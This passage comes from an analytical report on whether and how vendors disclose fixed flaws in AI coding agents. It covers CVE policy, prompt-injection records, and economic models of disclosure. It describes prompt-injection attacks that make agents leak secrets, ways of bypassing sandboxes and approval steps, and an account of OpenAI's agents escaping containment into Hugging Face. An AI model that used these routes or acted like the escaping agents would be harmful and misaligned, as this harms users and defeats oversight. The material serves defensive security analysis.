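Under these rules, neither company can use the pilot to expose the other. If Claude found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex, OpenAI would decide whether to give it a CVE number, because OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. A small firm that sells an agent and isn't a CNA has no such control, so the pilot could add more small vendors' agent flaws to the list while the largest vendors' own policies still determine which of their flaws appear.

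The role already involves far more flaws than those in the companies' own products. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 findings reported to maintainers of other software by 2 November. The maintainers had patched 629 of them, and the 5,087 findings had produced 733 CVE numbers and GitHub advisories. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of hash commitments, digital fingerprints of findings whose details are still private, so that anyone can check the details against them after release. A vendor could do the same for fixes to its own agents, publishing a fingerprint of the full account now and the account itself once the danger had passed. Vendors aren't asked to do this under the pilot. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* likewise covers flaws in other people's software, and refers outside reports about Anthropic to a separate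 policy.

### Whether a model can have a CVE number

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a position close to OpenAI's on model safety. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA therefore asks whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates one of these, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It argues that anyone with unrestricted access can manipulate any model, so assigning a number would only record a known type of attack again. It places the real weakness in the application that exposes the model without access controls, monitoring or output filters.

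NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned in training so that a hidden trigger causes bad behaviour. The tampered weights are a distinct object that defenders can track and remove. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also places attacks such as poisoning outside the traditional lists, but treats this as a reason to modernise how defenders share information.

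The opposing view is that a leak is a vulnerability whatever caused it. The bookkeeper's clients have lost their confidentiality whether the fault was in a permission check or in the model's training. This view fits the definition NVIDIA quotes at least as well as NVIDIA's own reading does. The official description of the prompt injection category, which CIRCL reproduces, also lists training as a place where the weakness can arise.

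The two sides agree that a harness flaw should get a CVE number. The upload that skipped approval, for example, is a discrete mistake in an application, with affected versions and a definite fix.

The two views give different answers when a model is retrained. In NVIDIA's view, the white text merely exploited normal model behaviour, and retraining changes how often that happens. If the leak is what counts, the old model was vulnerable and should have a record. But the new model's status would be hard to record. Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker, as Gray Swan's tests of Opus 5 showed, so "fixed" would be misleading and "affected" would apply to nearly every model on sale. NVIDIA is right that a list of such entries would help nobody.

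Even so, the claim that susceptibility belongs to models as a class goes too far. On Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, and a firm could use that difference to choose between them. NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is also weak, because application developers have no equivalent of parameterised queries for a language model. A small firm that buys a model can limit what it can do, which is often the best defence, but can't fix the model's tendency to follow injected instructions. If only applications can have CVE records, the firm that has to explain a flaw may be the one that knows least about its cause.

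Whether a filter change warrants a public record depends on what went wrong. OpenHuman, a desktop agent that connects to services such as Gmail and Slack, had an injection detector that checked only the user's messages, so malicious text could enter through the descriptions of outside tools. vuln.today's page on the same prompt injection category lists a numbered record for this flaw. That seems right, since a specific path lacked a check and the developer could add one. If a filter reads the text but misses a clever phrasing, an update would make it better at catching that phrasing, but a record would mostly show attackers which wording to vary. OpenAI's exclusion of defence-in-depth fixes makes more sense for this kind of flaw than for OpenHuman's.

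Amazon's CVE record for Kiro Web may offer a workable compromise. Amazon assigned the CVE number to the product but named five models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, with which the flaw could occur. Outsiders can see which models are involved, and the CVE programme doesn't have to decide whether a model can itself be vulnerable.

### What the prompt injection records contain

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion to the CVE list, classifies types of mistake. Its category for prompt injection is CWE-1427. CIRCL listed 32 records under it in early December 2026. GCVE's listing had 19 at an earlier date, and vuln.today showed 17 even though its newest entry was from November. These counts are small compared with the more than 7,000 CVE numbers that GitHub alone had published in 2026 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

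The category is also a poor measure of how many prompt injection flaws have CVE numbers. According to its guidance, a different category may fit better when the injected text comes from a third party, as on the supplier's web page. A vendor may also file a flaw under its consequence, such as running unauthorised commands. Some entries also look like mistakes. Of CIRCL's ten most recent at that point, eight were about AI products. Another described an ordinary flaw in IBM's operating system for business servers and did not mention a language model. The last described a Johnson Controls installer that could load the wrong file. It repeated the category's name, but the flaw had no apparent connection to a language model.

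| Product | Flaw | Information about the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro Web | Crafted content repeated by the agent could run commands | Amazon has addressed it and customers need do nothing |
| REMS | Chat messages could reveal hidden instructions | None |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | A named function passed unsafe text to the model | New version, with a link to the code change |
| Vikunja veans | Project titles and tasks entered the agent's trusted instructions | New version |
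| Strands Agents Tools | A prompt could switch off the masking of secrets | New version, with advice to replace exposed credentials |
| Vibe-Trading | The agent could run commands without an approval step | New version |
| LangAlpha | The agent could run code without approval and expose stored secrets | None |
| Lavish | A local server did not check who was sending requests | New version, with a link to the code change |

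None of the eight records explains in words how the fix works. Two link directly to the code change, which is public because the products are open source. The other six either mention a fix or list none. Linked advisories may give more detail.

That loss is smaller when the record describes the flaw well enough for another developer to work out the repair. Vibe-Trading's record does this, explaining that its tools passed the model's commands straight to the operating system without a list of approved commands or an approval step. A 2025 Salesforce record in GCVE's listing discloses only that prompt injection in a coding extension allowed changes to configuration files, and that version 3.3.0 was safe.

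The better records also show developers making the same mistake. In August 2026 Amazon assigned a CVE number to a flaw in which an injection could skip human approval by setting a parameter called `non_interactive` to true. An October record covers MoviePilot, an unrelated program, whose agent could bypass a list of forbidden commands by setting `confirm_dangerous` to true. Later that month Amazon assigned a number to the Strands flaw in the table, where a prompt could switch off the masking of secrets. In each case the developer had let the model switch off its own safeguard. Anyone who read the August record could check their own agent for such a switch without knowing how Amazon had fixed the flaw, and a silent fix would have kept that information from them. The records don't show whether MoviePilot's developers saw the August record or how long their own flaw had existed, so they can't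 establish that publication would have prevented it.

Third parties assigned six of the eight CVE numbers, and Amazon assigned the other two. Flaws in small open-source projects reach the list because a security firm or GitHub can assign them numbers. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, assigned a number to a way of making a chatbot called Millie answer questions outside its permitted topics, which is similar to the jailbreaks that OpenAI excludes. A customer who assumed the list was complete would conclude that small projects have most of the flaws in AI agents.

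### What another agent builder would still need

The Claude Code record from April 2026 is about as useful as a short record can be. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-35021* explains that the program put file paths inside double quotes in a system command, where the system still runs embedded commands, so an attacker who could choose a file path could run commands. Any developer can look for the same error, which behaves the same way every time because no model is involved.

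Prompt injection is less predictable, so it matters how often an attack works, but none of the eight records reports this. If an injection succeeds once in two hundred attempts, another builder who tries it ten times will probably see every attempt fail and may wrongly conclude that their agent is safe. For this reason, the category's guidance recommends repeating each test several times.

The same guidance calls for new tests whenever a developer adopts another model or updates the model's weights. But a CVE record normally ties a flaw to product versions, and the model can change while the version stays the same. An agent on the "unaffected" list may have become safe because its harness now blocks the action. A new model should then make little difference. If the agent became safe because its model stopped following the injected instructions, the next model might follow them again. Since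 "fixed" can mean either, a builder deciding whether to copy the repair needs to know which kind it was.

Even Amazon's unusually detailed Kiro record omits some of this. Amazon lists the five models after "such as", so a builder who uses a sixth can't tell whether Amazon tested it. Amazon also doesn't explain why those models were vulnerable, whether it changed how Kiro handles their output or only blocked the known attack, or whether anyone tried to bypass the fix afterwards.

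## Case reports of agent flaws fixed quietly and openly

Buyers and rival developers can rarely tell from a CVE record whether anyone tried to get around a fix. In 2025 and 2026, several security researchers tried to get around fixes to coding agents, and they published what they had reported, what the vendor changed and which attacks still worked. Most of these cases involve GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub can run automated jobs whenever someone opens an issue (a problem report) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and many projects use an AI agent in these jobs to sort issues or review changes. On a public project, any stranger can write the text the agent reads, and the job often holds keys that let it alter the project.

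### Comment and Control

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that a stranger could take over Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks pull requests for flaws. The harness copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt. Instructions in the title could make the agent run commands, collect the job's secret keys and post them publicly as if they were a security finding. Guan then found, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, that the same approach worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. He named the attack Comment and Control and published it on 15 April 2026.

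The details of the bounties and replies below come mainly from Guan's own post, which ThreatCluster, a security news site, reproduced as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026). The information about Google's change comes from an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | What the vendor changed | What the vendor told users | Bounty |
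|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Blocked the one command the attack had used | Added security warnings to the documentation | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | No advisory | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Nothing specific; GitHub was exploring further restrictions | No advisory | $500 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* called Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan's post gives the figure. The Next Web also reported that none of the three vendors assigned a CVE number. Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, then paid in November 2025. GitHub paid in March 2026.

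GitHub had first closed the report as a known issue it couldn't reproduce. Guan took the agent's code apart and showed that it contained protections against this kind of theft, and GitHub reopened the case. It then called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Anthropic replied that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

Anthropic's documentation warning was more useful in one way than an ordinary notice to update, because it applied to every version. Anthropic had blocked a single command, and Guan pointed out that another could read the same secrets. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, although he had not attempted a full bypass. An advisory saying the new version was safe would therefore have misled users. But a project that had installed the agent in September 2025 had no reason to reread the documentation,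 and nothing prompted its maintainers to check whether someone had already stolen their keys.

Other agent builders had most to learn from GitHub's case. GitHub had put three protections around Copilot Agent. A filter removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands but left them in the parent process, where those commands could still read them. A scanner looked for keys in anything the agent was about to publish but recognised them only in their usual form. A firewall limited outside connections but had to allow GitHub, and the stolen keys were sent out through it. GitHub already knew about the first gap when Guan reported it. Builders with similar protections could have tested for all three, but outsiders could read about them only in April 2026.

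Builders had other warnings of the general danger. BeyondMachines describes separate public research, PromptPwnd, which found the same pattern in Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. It calls the research the first confirmed demonstration of its kind, so PromptPwnd probably came out before Guan's post. Attackers also knew of the danger. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, in February 2026 attackers compromised an automated job at Cline, another coding agent. The job used an Anthropic tool. The attackers stole a publishing key and released a malicious version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours.

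The Cline attack came three months after Anthropic paid Guan and two months before he published. Cline used a different Anthropic tool, the more general Claude Code GitHub Action, so an advisory about Security Review might not have prevented the attack. It's hard to say whether Cline's maintainers would have read one, or changed their own workflow because of it.

### Two repairs to Claude Code's sandbox

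Claude Code has a network sandbox that should let it connect only to approved sites. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in it, both present from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025.

The first flaw made the sandbox treat an instruction to block all outside traffic as permission to allow all of it. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025. The flaw received a CVE number, but it was listed under a library called sandbox-runtime, not Claude Code, and Guan complained that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. For five weeks, a company could have believed its agent was blocked from outside traffic when it was not, and afterwards it had no easy way to find out.

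The second flaw arose because the sandbox's filter and the operating system read the same address differently. The filter matched it to an approved site, while the operating system connected to the attacker's. Anthropic put the fix in the library's public code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate because its own team had already found the flaw. Guan objected that Anthropic assigned no CVE number and left the fix out of its release notes.

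Guan may have rediscovered the flaw independently or found it through the public code change. Either way, three days after the new version came out, someone outside Anthropic knew how to exploit the old one, and users had not been told to update.

Keeping the code change private would not have helped much. Datadog Security Labs worked out an earlier Claude Code fix by downloading and comparing the old and new packages, although Anthropic doesn't make its patch code easy to obtain. Anthropic mentions some security fixes in Claude Code's changelog, but Pik (2026) complains in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* that they are listed among routine improvements, without an alert. An attacker who reads the changelog closely learns what to try on older versions, while most users never see it. Once Anthropic has described a flaw publicly, it gains little by not alerting affected users.

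### Claude Code's run of patches

In January 2026 RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, the tool that Cline had used. The flaw let a stranger take over some public projects by opening a single issue. GMO Flatt Security explains that the tool had two modes, and only one checked that a person, not an automated account, had triggered the job. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days and strengthened other protections through the spring, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code*. The public account came out in June.

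Five months is a long time for other builders to wait, but Anthropic had a better reason for silence here than with the sandbox. It was still closing related gaps, and its own project used the vulnerable setup, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the tool and spread it to everyone who used it. The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had used this exact route against a real target. RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system.

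Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the same tool and retested it after each repair. The notes on his August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three rounds over about three months.

1. The harness ran each command through 23 checks for suspicious text. One approved command had an option that named a program to run, and the checks treated the name as harmless. Anthropic removed most of the agent's access to commands.
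2. The harness allowed more than 40 file-reading commands without asking anyone. A second list was supposed to keep such commands inside the project's folder, but some commands were missing from it and could read files anywhere. Anthropic at first replied that this was outside its threat model. When Meged used a reporting feature to publish the secrets he had read, Anthropic closed that way out and left the file reading alone.
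3. The agent could fetch pages from about 98 approved sites without permission. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish files and see how often others download them. An attacker could make the agent leak a secret through its choice of which files to fetch.

The flaw in the third round became CVE-2026-54316. Its official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), gives a medium severity score of 6.0 and lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 up to the repair in 2.1.163. It also explains that Anthropic had approved a whole site on which strangers could publish, which is enough detail for another builder to act on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) listed the flaw on 17 June, and the official record followed on 23 June. Witts's *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026) reports that Meged first went public in late July, so anyone following the public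 databases could have learned of the flaw about a month earlier.

However, the record covers only the last step. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) mentions several Anthropic patches but gives only this number. A builder who read the record in June would know to check a list of approved sites, but not to compare the lists of permitted and restricted commands. Failing to compare them is probably the easier mistake to repeat, because separate parts of a harness often keep separate lists.

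The same secrets also leaked in other ways. Microsoft found that the GitHub Action withheld secrets from the agent's command tool but not from its file-reading tool. It told Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked the relevant system files on 5 May. Two weeks before Microsoft's report, Guan had publicly warned that system files would reveal the same secrets as the command Anthropic had blocked. Microsoft may have found the flaw independently, since it says it started looking after seeing injection attempts in public projects.

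Guan, Microsoft and Meged each found a different route to the secrets in Anthropic's GitHub tools. A fuller account of the first repair in November 2025 might have led someone to the other routes sooner, but it might also have led an attacker to them. Anthropic could, without publishing anything, have taken the secrets out of the agent's reach instead of blocking routes one at a time.

Microsoft's article also shows how a vendor or researcher can help users whose agents have flaws that nobody has found yet. It advises that no agent should have all three of these abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets, and acting on or communicating with the outside world. A project can follow that rule without understanding the attack, and the rule would also have limited the damage from Comment and Control.

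### Google's advisory for Gemini CLI

Google published a detailed advisory about Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, reproduces the text. Google gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10 and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with reporting it.

According to the advisory, Gemini CLI trusted any folder it ran in when no person was present, so a stranger could run code by supplying a settings file. In the mode that approves every action automatically, the tool also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. Version 0.39.1 changed both behaviours. Google told users which versions to install and gave separate instructions for jobs that handle trusted and untrusted text.

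This is the most useful vendor notice among these cases, but Google may have had little choice about explaining the fix, because it changed how automated jobs worked. Some jobs would have stopped loading their settings or failed without an obvious cause until users reconfigured them. The earlier change to Gemini's prompt broke nobody's setup, and Google made it without an advisory. The difference may be due more to how the two fixes affected users than to any change in Google's attitude to disclosure.

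MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-12537, appeared on 24 June, two months after the advisory, and contained less detail. It describes the settings file but not the ignored command list, and refers readers to Google's guidance for the rest. A security team that watched only the CVE list would have left a maximum-severity flaw unpatched from April to June.

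Meged added at Black Hat that Google had removed secrets from the process that ran Gemini's commands but left them in the parent process, where the agent could read them. GitHub had made the same mistake with Copilot Agent and had known about it before Guan's report. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing that silence harmed another vendor, because Google could have checked for the mistake if GitHub had described it earlier. Still, nobody has published when Google adopted its design or first learned of the problem, and Google's engineers might have found it without GitHub's help or ignored a notice from GitHub.

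OpenAI's Codex had a different fault. OpenAI used it on its own project in two stages. The first agent read a stranger's issue but had no power to act, and the second had a key that let it act on the first agent's output. Both worked in the same folder, so the first could leave instructions there for the second. OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs with separate folders and limited what they could write. From August, builders who pass work between agents could check for a shared folder, but it was Meged's talk that made this lesson public.

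### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers. CAISI was testing the agent under a voluntary agreement with the company. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could use the flaws to control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of CAISI's report and described them publicly on 12 September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

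CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with a prompt injection and got through about half the time. Security teams routinely give low priority to bugs that seem impossible to exploit. Even without knowing what these flaws were, a team whose product contains an agent can learn from this case that it should look at those bugs again.

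OpenAI left out the kind of flaw, the faulty component, the repair and the success rate afterwards. Publishing these details in September would not have endangered ChatGPT users, since they all had the fix. It might have endangered users of other companies' agents with the same flaws, which would be a good reason to tell those companies privately first. OpenAI didn't mention in its post whether it or CAISI did so. Microsoft had also repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, but it gave the flaw a CVE number.

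The repair was impressively fast, and a confidential arrangement with a capable tester may well have helped. But Anthropic took four days to fix RyotaK's main flaw and six to fix the one Microsoft found, and both researchers later published in detail. Vendors don't seem to need permanent secrecy to act quickly.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and it later updated its account several times (OpenAI, 2026).

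The models had got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package-download service, which runs on another company's software. OpenAI largely followed the practice of coordinated disclosure. It reported the flaw to the software's maker and did not name the product at first. On 28 July it identified the product as Artifactory and said it had also reported other Artifactory flaws that its models found during the review. OpenAI didn't explain how the exploit worked, but companies that run Artifactory now knew to watch for a fix.

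OpenAI described its own defences more vaguely, without enough detail for another laboratory to copy them. It promised "strict controls in infrastructure configuration", which would slow its research. It also promised stronger protections for training and testing, and better containment, monitoring and access controls.

The account of what went wrong was more useful to other laboratories. OpenAI disclosed that, to measure the models' full hacking ability, it had turned off the safeguards it uses in released products. The download service was the only permitted route out. A laboratory that tests its own models could check for the same combination on the day the post appeared, without knowing anything about the flaw in Artifactory.

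The different treatment makes some sense. Many other companies depend on Artifactory and need to install its maker's patch. OpenAI's new controls protect its own systems, and describing them in detail might help the next attacker, whether a person or an AI, plan around them. OpenAI was also still investigating when it made its vague promises in July, so they may not be its final word. It had asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings, and on 26 August it linked to findings of its own.

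Outsiders could also investigate without OpenAI's help. The security company HiddenLayer published an analysis of material that the agent had left in public Hugging Face repositories. It could do this because the intrusion reached another company's systems and the victim announced it. If the models had escaped only into OpenAI's internal network, outsiders would probably have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

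### Which cases become public

Nearly all these accounts exist because a researcher, a vendor or a victim decided to publish. A researcher who feels badly treated has more reason to write about a silent fix than one who is happy with the bounty. Flaws that a company finds and fixes internally seldom become public, and neither do attacks that nobody notices. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often vendors keep quiet, or how often keeping quiet does no harm.

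Anthropic appears in more of these cases than any other company. That doesn't mean it is the most secretive, since Claude Code is widely used and Guan, RyotaK and Meged each studied it repeatedly. Anthropic also worked openly with Check Point Research on flaws in how Claude Code handled project settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives two CVE numbers for that work.

A table from a talk at Black Hat Asia (2026) lists 21 command-injection flaws that the presenters had reported in eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Five of the flaws had CVE numbers. These included two of the four reported in Claude Code, but none of the three in Cursor or the four in Amazon's Kiro. The table gives a slightly wider view because it includes fixes that didn't make headlines. However, it covers only flaws that one group chose to look for, and a missing CVE number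 doesn't prove that a vendor said nothing.

Hyrax (2026) describes a closer comparison, in which several vendors received reports of the same general weakness, which lets an attacker make an agent run a planted program. Amazon assigned its version a CVE number and patched it promptly. GitHub assigned a CVE number and paid a bounty, but then lowered the severity rating. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable", and Google acknowledged the problem without giving a date for a fix. Even here, nobody counted how many users of each product were attacked afterwards, and the products have different users and settings.

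No vendor in these cases handled the same flaw both quietly and openly. If Anthropic had published an advisory about Comment and Control in November 2025, some projects would have taken the keys away from their agents, but some attackers would also have learned which projects to try first. The Cline theft shows that at least one group of attackers was ready to use this kind of flaw by February. It does not show how many others would have joined them or how many projects would have acted in time.

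## Models of when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

The effect of an earlier advisory about Comment and Control would have depended on how many attackers it tipped off and how many projects it prompted to act. In 2004, Peter Swire, a law professor, built a general model of secrecy on these two factors. Around the same time, economists were modelling how long an embargo should last and why competing firms share or withhold what they know. Some of these models' assumptions don't hold for AI agents.

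### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used."

Kerckhoffs held that designers should assume the enemy knows the method, whether or not anyone publishes it. Programmers often shorten this to "no security through obscurity" and treat it as a case for publishing everything, which is more than Kerckhoffs asked for. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding the workings of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on obscurity because it can create a false sense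 of security. They also argue that published attacks teach other designers what to avoid.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. The owner of a random key can also calculate how much work it would take to guess, which nobody can do for a method.

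Unlike the limit on where the bookkeeper's agent can upload files, a filter that works only while its phrases stay secret fails Kerckhoffs's standard. Every customer probably runs the same filter, and the vendor can't say how many attempts an attacker would need to work out what it blocks. An agent's defences could include something closer to a key, such as a random marker that surrounds untrusted text and changes with each request. The vendor doesn't have to publish its filter, but it shouldn't depend on the filter staying secret.

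### When secrecy helps

In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire wanted to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and named the four combinations of high and low benefit. This table adds the agent examples to his scheme.

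| Swire's name | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from the bookkeeper's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The rule that limits where the agent can upload files |
| Military | High | Low | The exact phrases that one vendor's filter looks for |
| Information sharing | High | High | How the upload flaw works, while other agents still have it |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that web pages can contain hidden instructions |

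The model uses only the values high and low, so it can't settle a close case. It is more useful for explaining why secrets become less effective as attacks are repeated. An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but survivors and onlookers will tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and worst when attackers can easily try again and share what they learn. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all face repeated attacks of this kind.

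Anyone can subscribe to most agents and try injections on them repeatedly. Swire also considered how much an attacker learns from each attempt, a variable that Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) singled out. A hidden camera stays useful longer than a pit because intruders may never notice the camera. OpenAI's decision to hide its agent's full reasoning makes sense because it can limit what an attacker learns from each attempt.

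Swire noted that a defender can also change its hidden defences between attacks, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned from earlier ones. A vendor that runs its filters on its own servers can do this cheaply by retraining them often without telling anyone. But it can't change the model's general openness to persuasion in the same way, and attackers already know about that weakness.

Swire concluded that disclosure is most valuable when many third parties need the information, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. A flaw that thousands of small firms may have copied into their own harnesses fits these conditions well, unlike a flaw shared by five large model developers, where one vendor could call the other four.

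Firms also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to attackers. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article in which he treated the competitive motive separately. Outsiders who see only that a firm has disclosed nothing usually can't tell whether its motive is security or competition.

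### How long an embargo should last

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the best length for an embargo, or "protected period". A body acting in the public interest, such as the CERT Coordination Center, sets the period, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. The vendor bears only part of the harm its customers suffer, so it usually patches later than is best for society. The public body can correct this by shortening the period. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

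In this model, the threat of publication makes the vendor hurry. No outsider could have made that threat over the Atlas attacks, because OpenAI found them itself. A deadline also can't guarantee an effective patch. Anthropic blocked the single command used in Comment and Control, a fix that could have met almost any deadline while leaving other routes open. The model covers only one vendor and its customers. If ten other products share the flaw, it may be too early to publish when the first vendor is ready.

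*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game in which releasing an update discloses the flaw, and users decide whether the update is worth installing. Disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can easily search for unannounced flaws. If searching is hard, silence protects the users who don't update. As AI makes searching easier, the argument for silence gets weaker, at least for flaws that an update removes completely.

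### Why firms free-ride or share

None of this explains why a vendor would help its rivals. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Each firm sets its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. If one firm shares part of what it learns, the other gets some of the benefit of the first firm's spending for free.

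In the simplest version, the information a firm receives from others replaces its own spending one for one. Suppose, with invented figures, that two agent vendors would each spend $100,000 alone, and that each must share half of what it learns. Each would then cut its spending to about $67,000, because that plus half of the other's $67,000 gives it the same protection as spending $100,000 alone.

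In more general versions of the model, sharing information can raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. Enforced sharing always reduces each firm's total expected cost in the model, although the two firms together still spend too little on security.

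If firms can instead choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is to share nothing. Sharing doesn't protect the firm that does it, and the partner who receives the information spends less on security and so has less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. For agents, the group would have to verify what each leak cost, which would be difficult because the bookkeeper's employer may not know that a leak occurred.

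Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition, which Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out. In their model, two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing may drive away a firm's customers if news of its breaches leaks, but customers also trust a product more when its maker learns from a rival.

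Under these assumptions, some sharing is profitable. When a firm helps its rival look safer, the rival can raise its price, which relieves the pressure on the firm to cut its own. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more rather than free-riding. Firms share more when they are larger and when their products are more similar.

However, Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything if one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product. Sharing between agent vendors therefore depends heavily on how customers react to a leak. Rivals have a reason to help the affected vendor if the leak puts businesses off agents altogether, but less reason if its customers switch to a rival. Both reactions are plausible, though switching seems likelier when buyers are comparing published attack success rates.

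Neither model includes an attacker who learns from what the firms share. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, leaked information drives away a firm's customers but doesn't give anyone a method of attack. These models can explain why a vendor might not warn its rivals, but they can't show whether a public warning would do more good than harm.

### Why AI may differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers attackers. It covers AI research that people could misuse, such as GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019. Researchers who wanted prompt publication borrowed arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments would transfer to AI research.

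How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps them most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread.

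Software flaws do well on these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw without help. A weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003 is at the other extreme. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system.

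Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be hard to fix, like flaws in physical locks. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and companies can't issue a patch that stops employees from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

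Agent flaws fall on both sides of this comparison. The exempted `ping` in Claude Code was an ordinary software mistake that could be patched. A model's tendency to obey instructions in white text is more like trust in a familiar voice, a useful habit that attackers exploit. But the vendor can still deliver an improved model to every user at once, which a locksmith can't do with a new lock. Agents therefore rate poorly on whether a complete solution exists, but very well on how easily a partial one spreads.

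AI also changes who is in the Goldilocks zone. A novice with a capable coding agent may be able to turn a two-line advisory into a working attack, so more people could use what vendors publish. More skilled groups with the same tools may find the flaw without the advisory. The net effect isn't obvious, but a small calculation shows what it depends on.

### A worked example

In this invented example, one vendor has fixed a flaw in its agent that ten other vendors' products still have. Attackers find and exploit the flaw in each product at an average rate of r times a month, and the other vendors take T months to fix it. If the rate is constant, each product has a probability of e^(−rT) of not being compromised in that time, so the expected number compromised is 10(1 − e^(−rT)).

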